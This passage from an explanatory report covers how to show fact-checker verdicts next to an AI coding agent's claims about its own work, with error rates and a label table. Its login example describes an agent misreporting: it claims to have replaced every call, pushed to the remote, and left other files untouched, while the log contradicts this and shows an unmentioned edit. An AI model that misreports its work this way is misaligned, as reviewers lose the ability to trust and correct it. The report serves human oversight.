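The reliability of an unflagged claim depends on the checker. In FaithDetector's test, 63 of the 1,893 unflagged claims (about 3%) were false or unsupported. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sample, 37 of the 66 claims that the judge accepted (56%) were false or unsupported. That sample overrepresented difficult claims, but an interface that showed the same green check mark for both checkers would still mislead reviewers.

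Even a 3% error rate adds up over a long report. If errors are independent, a report with 10 unflagged claims has about a 29% chance of containing at least one that is false or unsupported.

It is safer to show what the checker found next to each claim than to use a check mark or leave the claim blank. Suppose the system has rerun the tests in the login example and recorded 44 passes in E11. The labels might look like this:

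| Label | Claim | Text beside the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the log | "all 44 authentication tests pass" | E11: 44 passed. No files have changed since. |
| Partly supported | "replaced every call to `legacy_login`" | E7 and E8 edit two of the four files found in E6. |
| Contradicted by the log | "pushed to the remote" | E10: "ahead of remote by 1 commit" |
| No contrary entry found | "did not touch the database configuration" | Searched E1 to E11. Changes outside the log would not appear. |
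| Not checkable from the log | "the code is cleaner" | This is an opinion. |
| Not checked | Any claim on which the checker timed out | The check did not finish. |

The last three labels prevent a gap in the checking from looking like a pass. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies wanted a similar distinction. One preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find, and thought the other designs gave an unjustified impression of confidence.

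Unreported events need their own place in the display because the report has no claim to attach them to. In the login example, the edit to `auth/token.py` could appear above the report under "Changes not mentioned". Contradicted claims should also appear near the top, because a skimming reviewer may not reach the end of a long list.

A team can test its display by planting false claims that the checker misses. If reviewers catch fewer of these claims with the labels than without, the labels are making reviewers less careful.
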